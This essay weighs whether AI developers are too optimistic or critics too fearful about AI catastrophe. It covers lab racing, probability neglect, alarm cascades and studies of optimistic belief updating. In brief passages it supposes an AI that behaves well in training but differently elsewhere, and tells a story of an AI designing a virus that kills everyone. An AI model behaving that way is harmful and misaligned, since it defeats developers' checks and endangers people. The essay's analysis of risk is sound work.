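In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises others had relied on, and that this will make it harder for labs to trust each other and coordinate. If the Chicago model is right, that is a serious loss, because in the model a company that convincingly commits to going slowly leads its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

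### "Someone else will build it anyway"

Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the race is partly an excuse. Some AI researchers, when asked why they are building something so dangerous, now say that China will otherwise build it first, which would be worse. Yudkowsky and Soares say that researchers didn't give this answer when OpenAI began, and they think anyone who dreaded both outcomes would at least raise the idea of a treaty.

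They offer this as a guess, and a reason can be genuine even if it came late. OpenAI had fewer serious rivals in 2015 than it has now, so competition may have replaced whatever first motivated its founders. Some executives have since called for a joint slowdown. Bueno de Mesquita points out that companies might support common rules because these would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. A developer who merely underrated the danger would see less need for such rules.

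The belief that stopping would change nothing can also be false, and the error can change a lab's decision. In the two-lab example, a lab that counts catastrophe as a loss of 1,000 and faces a racing rival would cut the risk from 10 percent to 6 percent by holding back. Its expected payoff would be −41.2, compared with −55 from racing, so holding back is the better choice. But if the lab wrongly believes that holding back would cut the risk only to 9 percent, it expects −71.8 from holding back and races instead. A researcher who asked this lab for the chance of catastrophe in a race would hear the correct figure, 10 percent, and might conclude that the lab had no false beliefs, even though it underestimates how much holding back would reduce the risk.

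The belief that rivals will race is convenient because it lets developers do what they want without feeling responsible for the result. It is also hard to disprove, because a lab that expects its rivals to race will race itself. That gives the rivals a reason to race, and nobody finds out whether a pause would have lasted.

Developers may overrate the prize as well. Arguments for racing usually assume that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, or enough power to dominate everyone else. Dung (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubts this. He argues that racing would increase the danger of nuclear conflict and make safety research less likely to succeed, while international cooperation could, at much lower risk, keep an adversary from dominating. He concludes that racing is in nobody's self-interest. In the two-lab example, a lab with a loss of 300 would choose care over racing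 if it valued the prize at 40 instead of 100. If Dung is right, developers could be racing by mistake even if they know the odds of catastrophe.

Anthropic has since tried slowing down by itself. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Early that year, Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

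One morning's trading after a six-week delay is weak evidence of how much a long delay would hurt a company. Still, slowing down may hurt a company less than it does in the models, because a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that rival companies take more interest in a responsible practice after a few job candidates give it as a reason for turning them down.

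Amodei still thinks that stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable. One of his reasons is competition, since he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he also cites the technology's benefits and his belief that AI can be built safely, and he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. If he means this, competition alone does not explain Anthropic's decision to continue, which also depends on his judgment of the danger, and that judgment could be wrong.

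## The view that fear of catastrophe is the larger error

Amodei could also err by overrating the danger. Some critics of the AI safety movement think that fear is the more common mistake. In their view, people who talk about extinction have frightened themselves and then the public, and as a result, useful technology will come late or never.

### Dread and probability

When an outcome is dreadful enough, people may think about how bad it would be and hardly consider how likely it is. Sunstein (2002) calls this habit probability neglect. In *Probability Neglect*, he describes an experiment in which 83 University of Chicago students stated the most they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Sunstein randomly divided them into four groups. Two groups read that the risk was 1 in 1,000,000, and two read that it was 1 in 100,000. Within each pair, one group read only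 that the disease was cancer, while the other read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and ate away at the internal organs. The table shows the average answers.

| Risk of cancer | Plain description | Gruesome description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71.25 | $132.95 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194.44 | $241.30 |

On the standard theory, people should pay about ten times as much to remove a risk that is ten times as large. These students offered less than three times as much, even with the plain description. The average offer was 173 percent higher for the larger risk with the plain description and only 81 percent higher with the gruesome one, as Sunstein had predicted. But the difference was not statistically significant, and the increases in dollars were nearly the same, at $123 and $108.

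An earlier experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, which Sunstein cites, gave a clearer result. The median participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99 percent chance. When the threat was a painful electric shock, the median was $7 for the 1 percent chance and $10 for the 99 percent chance.

If people react to AI in this way, someone who pictures the death of everyone she loves may want the same ban whether the chance is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000. She may still be rational, because even a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, which could justify a drastic response.

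Probability neglect is also not the reverse of optimism bias, because a person can know the odds and still ignore them. It could explain why people demand drastic measures, but not why they give high estimates of a risk. The better evidence on estimates in Sunstein's paper is a study by the economist Kip Viscusi, who gave people conflicting reports about a danger, one from industry and one from the government. They treated the alarming report as more informative, whichever side it came from. This is the reverse of asymmetric updating. Some evolutionary theorists would expect it, since our ancestors lost less by fleeing an imaginary predator than by missing a real one.

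Sunstein thinks hope can also make people ignore probability. He quotes a lottery player who heard that his odds were 1 in 76 million and replied that it was just a number and he would win. An AI founder who pictures the end of all disease may be paying as little attention to the odds.

### How alarm spreads

A fear can grow without new evidence, as Kuran and Sunstein (1999) describe in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*. Usually, a few people voice alarm after a striking event. Others who know little about the subject take the alarm as information and repeat it. Some join in because they don't want to look callous or odd. This talk makes the danger easier to call to mind, so the availability heuristic makes it seem more likely, and more people become alarmed.

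Each person in such a cascade may be behaving sensibly, since copying others is often the best that someone with little information can do, but the group can still end up believing something false. Kuran and Sunstein add that a cascade can stay within a small circle, such as a core of activists. Suppose a respected researcher guesses that the chance of extinction from AI is 10 percent, and nine colleagues with no better estimate adopt her figure. A journalist who calls all ten will report that ten experts agree, although nine of them copied her guess.

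In *Availability Cascades*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, calls this theory the most important idea he has come across in twenty years. He opens with H. L. Mencken's remark that politicians keep the public alarmed with mostly imaginary hobgoblins. Kuran and Sunstein are more even-handed, saying that campaigns to raise alarm often do good by making people face long-neglected problems, and that corporations run such campaigns too. A fear that spread by repetition may therefore still be correct. Confidence can spread in the same way, for instance in a lab where new engineers see that nobody senior is worried and keep their doubts quiet.

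### Earlier panics about technology

In 1941 an American paediatrician who had studied hundreds of children concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. Orben (2020) uses this case in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* to introduce a pattern she also finds in reactions to comic books, television, video games and social media.

The cycle has four stages. People notice a worrying change in society, such as rising juvenile crime, and blame it on a new technology. Politicians take up the cause, which wins them attention, and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch because they have no theory that carries over from the last technology. Before they reach a conclusion, a newer technology arrives and people start worrying about that instead.

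Sceptics can easily add AI to this list, although Orben's cases are about children's health and behaviour rather than human extinction. These panics also faded mostly because people found something newer to worry about, not because research had shown the fears to be groundless. Orben thinks someone will eventually invent a harmful technology, and warns that if governments wait for proof, it may by then be too entrenched to control.

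She traces extreme hopes and fears to a shared assumption that technology changes society by its own force and people can do little to steer it. In one study she cites, 53 percent of policymakers agreed that nobody could stop technology. Developers who say that someone else will build dangerous AI anyway hold a similar view.

### Estimates that may have been too high

The philosopher David Thorstad has looked for exaggeration in published estimates of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. He mainly criticizes effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long worried about AI. His *Blog update* (2023) outlines a series of essays called "Exaggerating the risks".

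One of Thorstad's examples is climate change. The philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from it at 0.1 percent over the next hundred years, a figure repeated in *I think most climate scientists do not predict human extinction from warming*, a comment on an effective altruism forum. Thorstad finds too little support for that figure. He reviewed the evidence on crop failure, heat stress, sea level and runaway warming in a report by John Halstead, and sees no credible scientific basis for high estimates of the near-term risk. According to *Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change*, nineteen experts vetted the report, which puts the chance that climate change kills everyone very near zero.

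Part of the gap may come from definitions, because Ord's figure also covers disasters that leave survivors. If Halstead is right, though, a careful writer still overrated a danger that scientists have studied for decades, and he could have made a bigger mistake, in either direction, about one with no data. Thorstad therefore examines the arguments about AI separately, in essays on Joe Carlsmith's report about AI systems that seek power. One discusses instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different goals would nearly all find power useful. Even a large exaggeration might leave a serious risk. If 10 percent were ten times too high, the true figure would be 1 percent, a thousand times the limit for a bridge.

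Thorstad also argues that high estimates of existential risk give less support to work on reducing it than people suppose. In Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023), he advises those who think this work is very important to stop trying to convince people that the risk is already high. If the risk of extinction were 20 percent in every century, humanity could expect to survive four more centuries on average, and making the present one perfectly safe would raise that to five. If the risk were 1 percent, it would raise the average from 99 centuries to 100. The gain is one century either way, because a humanity that always faces high risks won't last long even if it survives this century.

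The argument fails if the danger is high now but will fall later, a possibility that Thorstad calls the time of perils and examines at length. The argument also concerns only the value of the distant future. For people alive today, removing a 20 percent risk of death is worth far more than removing a 1 percent risk.

### The charge against people who warn about AI

Critics use similar ideas to explain why some AI researchers expect a catastrophe. People who already fear AI are more likely to study its dangers, so a survey of safety researchers could produce high estimates even if the evidence were weak. Once in the field, their funding and reputation depend on the danger being taken seriously. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen called the fear of AI a moral panic and wrote that people with jobs in AI risk are paid to be doomers. General pessimism about the world could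 raise researchers' estimates further.

Stories may also take the place of evidence. A story in which an AI system designs a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and kills everyone within a week is easier to remember than a technical argument about training. But each detail that makes the story more vivid also makes it less probable. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists names that critics have given to worries about AI, including "technopanic" and "Terminator-like fantasies".

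If the critics are right that the fear of catastrophe is exaggerated, it may have helped cause the race to build AI as well as slowing AI down. Sunstein and Zeckhauser, in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, note that people who are afraid to fly can increase their risk by driving instead. Founders who dreaded a rival's superintelligence may have made a similar mistake when they started companies to build a safer one first.

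The machine-learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope base their case for optimism on how AI systems work, not on anyone's psychology. In *AI is easy to control*, a 2023 essay on the website AI Optimism, they put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1 percent. They point out that developers can inspect and change every number inside an AI system, which nobody can do with a human brain, and that training adjusts those numbers directly to produce the behaviour developers want. Parents and schools have much cruder tools, yet most children grow up to be decent people. Belrose and Pope also expect AI systems to pick up human values easily, because they learn from human writing.

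Someone can see every number in a system without understanding what the numbers do, and a system that behaves well in training may behave differently elsewhere. These are disagreements about engineering. Experiments on AI systems can help settle them, but a theory about why Belrose and Pope are hopeful, or why their opponents are afraid, would not.

### Replies to the charge

A long record of false alarms doesn't make the next one false. If only one in fifty warnings that a technology could kill everyone were correct, someone who knew nothing else about a new warning should still give it a 2 percent chance of being right, and few people would board an aircraft that had a 2 percent chance of crashing.

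Some alarms also look false because people acted on them. In the 1970s and 1980s scientists warned that chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the chemicals out, and the layer has begun to recover. Someone who judged warnings only by whether disaster followed would count this one as a false alarm. Other cases are harder to judge. Programmers spent years repairing computers that might have failed on 1 January 2000, and people still argue about how much of that work was necessary.

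The sceptics have interests as well. Andreessen's firm stands to gain if governments leave AI companies alone. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, compares AI developers to the tobacco companies that assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and lists optimism bias among the reasons researchers dismiss the danger. But his own reputation is tied to the danger being real. The "scientific consensus" on AI risk that he says sceptics reject is a consensus among AI safety researchers, many of whom presumably entered the field because they were worried. He doesn't count most AI researchers as the right experts, since knowing how to build AI isn't the same as knowing how to make it safe. The distinction is fair, but it leaves people who were already worried to judge whether the worry is justified.

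Values may also influence both camps. *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2005) criticises Sunstein's account of public fear from a cultural point of view. With AI, someone who distrusts large companies may readily believe that they are building something deadly, while someone who distrusts governments may suspect that the danger is an excuse for regulation.

### When an explanation by bias is worth believing

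Each side can thus accuse the other of having a stake in its own view. Optimists start companies and pessimists start safety institutes, and both then earn their living from what they already believed. If a researcher would have reason to give a high estimate of the risk whether or not AI was dangerous, her estimate is weak evidence of danger. Her motive isn't evidence of safety either, so someone who learns of it should trust her estimate less and examine her arguments more closely.

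Far more money depends on building AI than on warning about it, though, and a warning is harder to dismiss when the person giving it would lose money if the public believed it. Critics answer that when the head of an AI company calls his product dangerous, he is also advertising how powerful it is. That answer would be more convincing if the warnings were vague and the company lost nothing by giving them than if the company also delayed its own products.

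Bias is a credible explanation for a belief when it predicts something that the rival explanation doesn't. If people who expect catastrophe are too fearful in general, they should also have overestimated the chance of smaller AI harms, which researchers can check using forecasts whose dates have passed. Trained forecasters give lower odds of catastrophe than AI experts do, but this doesn't show which group is biased. If jobs in AI safety create the fear, people's estimates should rise after they join a safety institute and fall after they leave for other work. Psychologists could also show both camps reassuring and alarming safety results of equal strength, and test whether either camp updates more on one kind than the other.

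Sunstein's arsenic experiment would also work for AI. Researchers could tell separate groups that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000, describe the catastrophe vividly to some people and plainly to others, and ask how costly a precaution they would support. If the odds mattered much less to people who read the vivid description, that would be evidence of probability neglect, because valuing human survival highly should affect readers of both descriptions alike.

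Testing for a cascade would require estimates people made before they knew what their colleagues thought. Repetition would be a likely cause if newcomers' estimates started low and rose towards the figure that everyone quotes, but not if their estimates were just as high before they had heard other people's.

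## Whether the experiments show a real bias

The view that AI developers underestimate the risk of catastrophe relies on decades of experiments in which people seemed too optimistic about their own lives. Some psychologists think many of those results are statistical artefacts, produced by the method of measurement and not by the participants. If they are right, developers may still be too optimistic, but the experiments give much less reason to expect it.

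### How accurate people can look optimistic

Suppose 5 people in a group of 100 will get a certain disease, and everyone knows their own fate. A researcher asks each of them to compare their risk with the average person's, on a scale from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). The 5 who will fall ill answer +3. The other 95 could answer −3, since their risk is zero, but they are cautious and answer −1. The average answer is 0.05 × 3 − 0.95 × 1, or −0.8. Researchers who use Weinstein's method of comparing people with their peers would call this group optimistic, even though nobody in it is wrong about their own risk.

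The psychologists Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn made this objection in 2011, in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events: a cautionary note*. The answers in the example fail to cancel out because the scale is too short. Each of the 5 unlucky people would have to answer +19 to balance the other 95. Harris, de Molière and colleagues point out in *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (2017) that in one earlier experiment, people did look less optimistic on a scale from −100 to +100 than on one from −4 to +4.

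A longer scale only partly solves the problem. A small random sample is more likely to include too few members of a rare group than too many, so it will often underrepresent the people who ought to give high answers.

Honest mistakes about the average risk can have a similar effect. People tend to overestimate rare risks, partly because there is more room to err upwards than downwards. Suppose a disease strikes 5 percent of people but everyone thinks it strikes 10 percent. Everyone also takes a test, which is positive for 80 percent of those who will get the disease and 20 percent of those who won't. Someone who reasons correctly from the wrong average will put their own risk at 31 percent after a positive result and 2.7 percent after a negative one. About 23 percent of people test positive, so the average estimate of personal risk is 9.2 percent. These people are too pessimistic, since the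 true figure is 5 percent. But a researcher who compared their estimates would call them optimists, because 9.2 percent is lower than the 10 percent they assign to the average person.

Researchers can test this objection by asking people about rare good events, such as marrying a millionaire, as well as rare bad ones. If most people correctly rate themselves below average for a rare event, they will look pessimistic about the good events and optimistic about the bad ones. If they are thinking wishfully, they will be optimistic about both.

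### Five attempts to find wishful thinking

Harris and colleagues first tested this prediction on 102 female students at Cardiff University. They used most of Weinstein's events, added some rarer good ones, and asked the students to compare their chances with other people's on a scale from −5 to +5. The students rated their chances of the bad events as below average (mean −0.32), as Weinstein would have expected, but they also rated their chances of the good events as below average (mean −0.46).

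On average, the students thought they were more likely than their peers to start on a salary over £20,000 (+0.40), but less likely to start on over £30,000 (−0.84) and less likely still to start on over £40,000 (−1.38), though they presumably wanted the highest salary most. The perceived frequency of events explained 58 percent of the variation in ratings between events, and desirability by itself explained nothing further. Weinstein may have found optimism about good events because his list included fairly common ones, such as owning a home.

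Kruger and Burrus had already found this pattern and attributed it to self-centredness. In their explanation, when a student is asked about a rare illness, she thinks about how unlikely she is to get it and forgets that other people are just as unlikely to get it. That would be a real mistake, but not one caused by hope. Harris and Hahn's account implies that she may not be making a mistake.

The artefact could still have hidden some optimism, so Harris and colleagues ran four more experiments in which it couldn't arise. They showed 96 students grids representing hospital beds, with the infected beds in black. Half the students estimated their own chance of ending up in an infected bed, and the other half estimated the chance for a student called Sarah. Everyone saw the same grids, which were 5, 52 or 95 percent black. If anything, the students who estimated their own chance gave slightly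 higher figures. Depending on the grid, the results were 6 to 11 times more likely if there was no optimism than if there was.

Next, 389 Americans read two stories online. In one, either they or a poor student would lose $100 if at least two out of four dice throws came up six. In the other, a container of poison might fall where it would contaminate the water supply of their own city or of a city in Europe. Other participants read harmless versions of both stories. People rated an outcome as more likely when it was bad than when it was harmless, and whether they would be the victims made no reliable difference. Across all versions of the dice story, the average estimate was about 23 percent, while the true chance is 13 percent.

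Harris and colleagues then put real money at stake. On the University College London campus, they told 200 people about a game in which a player draws four times from a bag of six counters, one of them red, and puts the counter back after each draw. The chance of drawing the red counter at least once is 52 percent. In some versions, the player loses £5 if that happens. People estimated the chance at 46 percent on average when the player could lose money and 37 percent when nothing was at stake. They underestimated it in both cases, but by less when the player could lose money.

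Oddly, people who would play the game themselves didn't report being more affected by a loss than people judging it for someone else. Harris and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment, hiding the £5 in an envelope with a note saying that it now belonged to the participant. Among the 189 people who passed all the checks, those who could lose their own £5 thought a loss more likely than those judging for another player.

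These experiments are good evidence that wanting a certain result doesn't make people misread a grid or a game of chance. They are weaker evidence about marriages, businesses or AI systems, where people have to decide which facts matter. For example, a driver who thinks he is safe may remember his careful habits and forget the night he nearly fell asleep at the wheel. Participants looking at a grid have no such facts to leave out, and little reason to try when they can lose only £5.

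The artefact also affects only some kinds of evidence. According to *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism*, the criticisms apply mainly to studies of groups whose members compare themselves with others. They don't apply to Dawson's household survey, for example, because Dawson checked each forecast against the income that followed.

### Good news and bad news

Asymmetric updating would explain how people stay optimistic even though their experience keeps contradicting their expectations. *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality* (Sharot, Korn and Dolan, 2011) describes an experiment that tests for it without asking people to compare themselves with anyone.

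1. A screen names one of 80 misfortunes, such as Alzheimer's disease or a robbery, and the participant has up to six seconds to estimate the chance that it will happen to her.
2. The screen then shows how often it happens to people living in similar circumstances.
3. After she has done this for all 80 misfortunes, she goes through the list again and gives a new estimate for each.

Suppose a woman puts her chance of getting cancer at 40 percent and then learns that the average is 30 percent. Sharot and colleagues count this as good news. If she had started at 10 percent, they would count the same figure as bad news. In their example, the 40 percent estimate falls to 31 percent, while the 10 percent estimate rises only to 14.

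Nineteen people took part, aged between 19 and 27 according to Scientific American's *Neural Responses Reveal Our Optimistic Bent*. Fifteen of them changed their estimates more after good news than after bad. For every extra 10 points between their estimate and the average, people moved their estimates about 7.2 points further after good news, but only 3.3 points further after bad news. All 19 participants showed a difference in this direction.

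Sharot and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Participants remembered the good and bad figures equally well, so they hadn't forgotten the bad news. The difference remained after allowing for how common each misfortune was and how often participants had experienced it. To control for any difference in how participants treated high and low numbers, the researchers asked them in half the trials to estimate the chance that the misfortune would not happen.

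The participants did all this in a brain scanner, and in those who scored high on dispositional optimism, activity in one region at the front of the brain followed the size of bad surprises less closely. This doesn't show that they were wrong to respond weakly, because someone with a good reason to discount a figure might show the same activity. For example, a non-smoker has good reason to give less weight to the average rate of lung cancer than a smoker does.

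### Unequal changes without bias

Shah, Harris and colleagues argued in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (2016) that this experiment has its own artefact. They compared how much people revised their risk estimates with the revision required by Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for updating a belief in light of evidence. For a personal risk, the rule uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A person's odds are the average odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, a number that reflects what she knows about herself.

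A woman whose family history doubles her odds of a disease might believe that the average risk is 20 percent, which means odds of 0.25. Her own odds would then be 0.5, so she would put her risk at 33.3 percent. If she learns that the average is really 30 percent, her estimate should rise by 12.8 points, to 46.2 percent. If she learns that it is really 10 percent, her estimate should fall by 15.2 points, to 18.2 percent. Because she was wrong about the average by 10 points in both cases, a researcher could mistake the difference for asymmetric updating, even though she calculated each estimate correctly.

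A worse problem arises when the researcher classifies news as good or bad. An average risk of 30 percent is bad news for the participant, because she had thought the average was 20 percent. The researcher counts it as good news because it is lower than the 33.3 percent she gave as her own risk. When she raises her estimate of her own risk, as she should, the researcher records that she moved in the wrong direction.

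The artefact can also produce false pessimism. Suppose instead that the true average is 20 percent, and that two women whose odds are double the average start out believing it is 10 percent and 30 percent respectively. When they learn the true figure, the first raises her estimate of her own risk by 15.2 percentage points and the second lowers hers by 12.8, so bad news has the larger effect. If both women had half the average odds, good news would again have the larger effect, by 6.5 points to 5.8. The artefact's direction therefore depends on how much the participants know about themselves and on which figures they see.

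*The need to control for regression to the mean* warns that people's answers may also drift without any news. Someone who happens to give an unusually high first estimate will probably give a lower one the second time, which looks like a response to good news if the first estimate was above the average. Unusually low estimates drift upwards in the same way, so this creates a false asymmetry only if the drift is stronger in one direction. Researchers can measure the drift by asking people twice without showing them an average in between.

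Shah and colleagues ran five experiments and found no evidence of optimistic updating. They thought that nobody had yet designed a robust test, and that researchers could only apply several flawed methods and compare the results.

A robust test for optimism bias is difficult partly because people often change their minds too little, whether the news is good or bad. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* describes this conservatism as widespread. Someone who barely reacts to an alarming figure may therefore be generally slow to change her mind, and a researcher would need to check how she reacts to a reassuring one before calling her an optimist.

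### The reply

Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, accepted that researchers could mistake bad news for good but said this happened too rarely to matter. Two earlier studies had asked people to estimate the average risk as well as their own, so the researchers could classify the news correctly. People in both studies still responded more to good news than to bad.

Garrett and Sharot also reanalysed the answers of 32 people and found that changes after bad news were further from the Bayesian answer than changes after good news. Shah and colleagues had produced false optimism in a simulation by giving 93 percent of their simulated people a likelihood ratio below 1, meaning below-average odds. The ratio averaged 1.12 in Garrett and Sharot's data, and another research group had found an average of 1.55. With ratios like these, the simulation should make people look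 pessimistic.

This is a better answer to the simulation than to the general objection. An average of ratios can mislead. If one person has double the normal odds and another has half, their ratios average 1.25, even though the two are equally far from normal in opposite directions. The direct comparison with the Bayesian answer is stronger evidence. Other researchers have since fitted two Bayesian models to such data, and the biased model, which treats good and bad news differently, fitted better than the one that treats them alike.

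The two sides also disagreed about good events. Shah and colleagues had found that people responded more to bad news than to good news about good events, such as learning that something pleasant was less common than they thought. They argued that the same artefact made people look optimistic about bad events and pessimistic about good ones.

Garrett and Sharot blamed the choice of events. Some of the good ones, such as receiving a present or eating at a favourite restaurant, happen to nearly everyone, so a person who answers 99 percent has almost no room to go higher. Marks and Baines (2017) explain in *Optimistic belief updating despite inclusion of positive life events* that Shah and colleagues also invented the averages people saw in three of the five experiments. As a result, for good events, the average gap between a person's estimate and the figure on the screen was 13.6 points when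 the news was bad and 7.3 when it was good. People usually change their estimates more when the gap is bigger, so they would have looked pessimistic even if they weren't.

To show how strong this effect can be, Garrett and Sharot simulated people who gave a random first estimate and then moved a random distance towards the average. When most of the averages were low, as in two of Shah's experiments, all 1,000 simulated experiments showed false optimism about bad events and false pessimism about good ones. When the averages were spread evenly around 50 percent, only about 5 percent of the simulated experiments showed a false result, which is the rate expected by chance.

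They then ran a new experiment about ordinary events in the coming month, such as arguing with a relative or discovering a song. The averages came from a survey of 227 other people, who reported which of these events had happened to them in the past four weeks. People responded more to good news than to bad news, for both good and bad events. Marks and Baines tested 51 people on 20 good and 20 bad events from Shah's list, with good and bad news that were more evenly matched in how surprising they were. They also found optimistic updating with the good events included.

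This part of the reply seems right to me about the good events, but it also supports the critics. If a slightly lopsided list of events can make people look pessimistic when they aren't, it can also make them look falsely optimistic, and an experimenter might not notice.

### Events that nobody cares about

A bias towards good news should disappear when the news is neither good nor bad. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, therefore repeated the experiment with neutral events. They ran three preregistered versions with 300 people in total. People still seemed to respond more in one direction than the other, which optimism can't explain. But the result varied with the sample and the method of analysis.

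Garrett and Sharot (2023) examined these data and a fourth experiment by the same team in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*. The table gives the p-value for each analysis, which is how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference. The "ideal change" is the change that Bayes' theorem requires.

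| Method of analysis | Exp. 1 (100 people) | Exp. 2 (100) | Exp. 3 (100) | Exp. 4 (200) | All four (500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the ideal change | 0.049 | 0.044 | 0.013 | 0.22 | 0.001 |
| Share of the ideal change | 0.001 | 0.784 | 0.449 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Learning model | 0.001 | 0.704 | 0.324 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Change per point of surprise | 0.001 | 0.662 | 0.540 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

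All four methods show a difference in the first experiment, and none does in the fourth, which was the largest. Garrett and Sharot's conclusion that there is no bias for neutral events is too strong to draw from this table, because the combined results show a clear difference by one method and narrowly miss the usual threshold by the other three. Burton and colleagues had concluded only that the experiment and its methods of analysis are unreliable, which the table supports.

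Garrett and Sharot also collected new data from 100 people online, using 39 everyday events such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks. They chose events with average likelihoods between 10 and 70 percent and let people answer between 3 and 77 percent, so that people had about as much room to overestimate as to underestimate. Each person rated about 19 of the events as neutral. For those events, people changed their estimates about equally whether the average was higher or lower than they had thought (p = 0.74).

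Garrett and Sharot's study is the best evidence that the usual version of the experiment doesn't create an asymmetry by itself. It contains about 1,900 answers, more than Sharot's original study. But Garrett and Sharot hadn't registered their plans in advance, and they were defending their own method.

### One's own risk and everyone's risk

Most of these experiments concern misfortunes that happen to some people and not others. Garrett and Sharot (2014), in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*, also studied beliefs about the population as a whole. They asked 32 people to estimate their own risk and the average risk of each of 80 misfortunes, showed them the true average, and asked for both estimates again.

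Good news changed people's estimates of their own risk more than bad news did, even after the researchers controlled for differences such as the size of the surprise. The same asymmetry initially appeared in people's estimates of the average risk, but it was no longer significant once the researchers classified the news by those estimates and controlled for differences between the good and bad news. One difference was that people received more good news than bad, because they had overestimated the average more often than they had underestimated it.

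This study had only 32 participants, so it doesn't prove that people are unbiased about the population. But the finding matters for a shared risk such as an AI catastrophe, because a lab director can't discount that risk by telling herself she is less vulnerable than most people, as a smoker might with lung cancer. Viscusi's participants gave more weight to the more alarming of two conflicting reports, which also suggests that people may treat news about a danger in the world differently from news about their own prospects.

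A lab director could still be too optimistic about her own team's safeguards, but nobody has shown that the results for illness and robbery apply to such judgements.

### Depression and threat

If asymmetric updating is real, it should be weaker in some people or situations than in others, whereas a pure artefact would be more likely to affect everyone who saw the same events and figures. *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* compared healthy people with people who had depression. The table shows how many points each group moved towards the average.

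| Group and type of event | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, bad events | 12.49 | 7.98 |
| Healthy, good events | 7.82 | 7.82 |
| Depressed, bad events | 10.50 | 11.34 |
| Depressed, good events | 8.75 | 10.26 |

Healthy people showed a clear asymmetry for bad events, and depressed people showed none. This fits a real bias, although the two groups may have started from different estimates and so been surprised by different amounts. For good events, Garrett and Sharot had found that healthy people favoured good news, and Shah and colleagues had found that they favoured bad news, but here they favoured neither. However, the difference between the results for good and bad events could have arisen by chance.

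Depressed people may have a pessimistic bias rather than simply being more realistic. In *Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias*, the journalist Dolan (2026) reports on a recent study in which people with symptoms of depression were too pessimistic about good events in their future.

Researchers who study updating often exclude people with signs of depression. Garrett and Sharot left out 6 of 38 people in 2014, and Marks and Baines left out 9 of 60. There are good reasons for this, but it probably makes their results overstate the average asymmetry in the whole population.

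Fear seems to weaken the asymmetry too. In 2018 Neil Garrett, Tali Sharot and colleagues reported in *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat* that it vanished when people felt threatened. They created the threat in a laboratory experiment and also tested firefighters on duty, whose sense of threat varied naturally. People who were more anxious and physically aroused took in bad news better. The bias towards good news may therefore appear only when people feel safe.

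A French study of 123 people found a similar effect. The 58 who took part outside the Covid-19 pandemic responded more to good news than to bad, but the asymmetry faded among the 65 who took part during it, mainly because they took in good news less well. Both studies found that threat reduces the asymmetry, but they differ on how. The French researchers also couldn't assign people to the two groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

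This suggests that staff at an AI company may take an alarming test result more seriously when they already feel in danger. But the threats in these studies were immediate, and a catastrophe that might happen in ten years may not frighten anyone enough to have the same effect.

### How much survives, and what would settle it

Comparative optimism about rare misfortunes is the weakest evidence of wishful thinking, because people with accurate beliefs would show much of the same pattern. This objection does not apply to optimism that researchers measure against later events, but that optimism can be small, as it was in Dawson's survey.

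People without depression probably do respond more to good news than to bad news about their own risk of misfortune. The asymmetry remained when the news was classified better, and it didn't appear for neutral events in the 2023 experiment. In the comparison with depressed people, the gap between responses to good and bad news was about 4.5 percentage points. In Sharot's original study, the response to good news was about twice as strong as the response to bad news, but that figure is uncertain because the study had 19 participants. Much of the supporting evidence comes from one research group. Results for good events conflict, and there is little evidence of the bias for risks to the whole population.

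To decide between the two sides, researchers would need to change how much people want an event while keeping the numbers the same. They could show people some of the balls in a large urn, ask them to estimate the chance that the next one will be red, and then reveal information that should raise or lower that chance by equal amounts. A red ball would win £50 for some people, lose £50 for others and make no difference to the rest. If the asymmetry is an artefact, all three groups should show it in the same direction. If it comes from hope, people who would lose money on red should respond more when red becomes less likely, and people who would win should respond more when it becomes more likely.

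Experiments with urns give people little opportunity to make the excuses they make about their own lives, so the researchers should also use real events that some people want and others dread, such as moving abroad or having a third child. They would need to match people who started with similar estimates of the event's likelihood, because those who want to move abroad really are more likely to go.

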